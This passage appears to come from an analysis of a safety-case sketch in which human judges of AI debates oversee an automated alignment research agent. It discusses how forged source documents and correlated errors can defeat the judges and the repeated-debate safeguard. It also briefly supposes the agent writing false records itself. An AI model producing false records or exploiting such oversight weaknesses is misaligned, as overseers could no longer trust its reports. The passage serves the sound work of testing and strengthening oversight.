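The second claim requires human judgements to have "bounded systematic error". Random mistakes should cancel out during training, but mistakes that are consistently in the same direction will not. The sketch proposes using trial debates as evidence, and comparing the judgements with known answers where possible. The test described here is such a trial, with manipulated documents added.

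Suppose judges are wrong in 29 of 293 debates, or 10%, when one document in five is false. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. This result would support a claim that judges err at most 15% of the time on similar questions with similar forgeries. It wouldn't show that 15% is low enough, and the sketch doesn't settle whether it is. According to the sketch, results on questions with checkable answers also may not carry over to questions without them.

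An average of 10% can also hide a systematic error, because it could mean either that each claim misleads one judge in ten or that one claim in ten misleads every judge. The second case is much worse, since training would reward the same wrong answers every time. To distinguish these cases, the team needs several judges on some of the claims, even though this adds little to the sample size. It should also ask people who know the protocol to choose which documents to change. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that debates over fixed, assigned claims measure average performance, not performance on the worst claims that an adversary could reach.

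Besides distorting human judgement, a manipulated pool threatens other parts of the sketch:

- **Stability.** The sketch relies on stable arguments, but these withstand only small changes in probability. A forged document can move a subclaim from almost certainly false to almost certainly true.
- **Continued retraining.** Retraining can't keep the agent honest if the judges' rewards depend on forged documents.
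- **Tolerance of errors.** The sketch cautiously assumes that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, but that there are few of them. One false document cited in many debates could produce many errors at once.

The sketch's final safeguard is also vulnerable. Several debates examine each paper the agent writes, and the paper must pass all of them before anyone uses it. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of passing a false paper, five debates would all pass it only once in 100,000 times. If all five rely on the same forged dataset, the chance that they all pass it could stay close to 10%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the same concern about safety research in general, where treating related results as independent makes the overall assessment too confident.

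The agent in the sketch works in an offline data centre, which should stop outsiders from changing documents during a run. Working offline doesn't help if someone falsified the documents before the company loaded them, or if the agent writes false records itself.

A test result also goes out of date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for departing from practice in safety-critical industries, where a safety case covers hazards throughout a system's life. A pool drawn from the live web can change daily, so the team should repeat at least a small version of the test whenever the sources, the search program or the models change.
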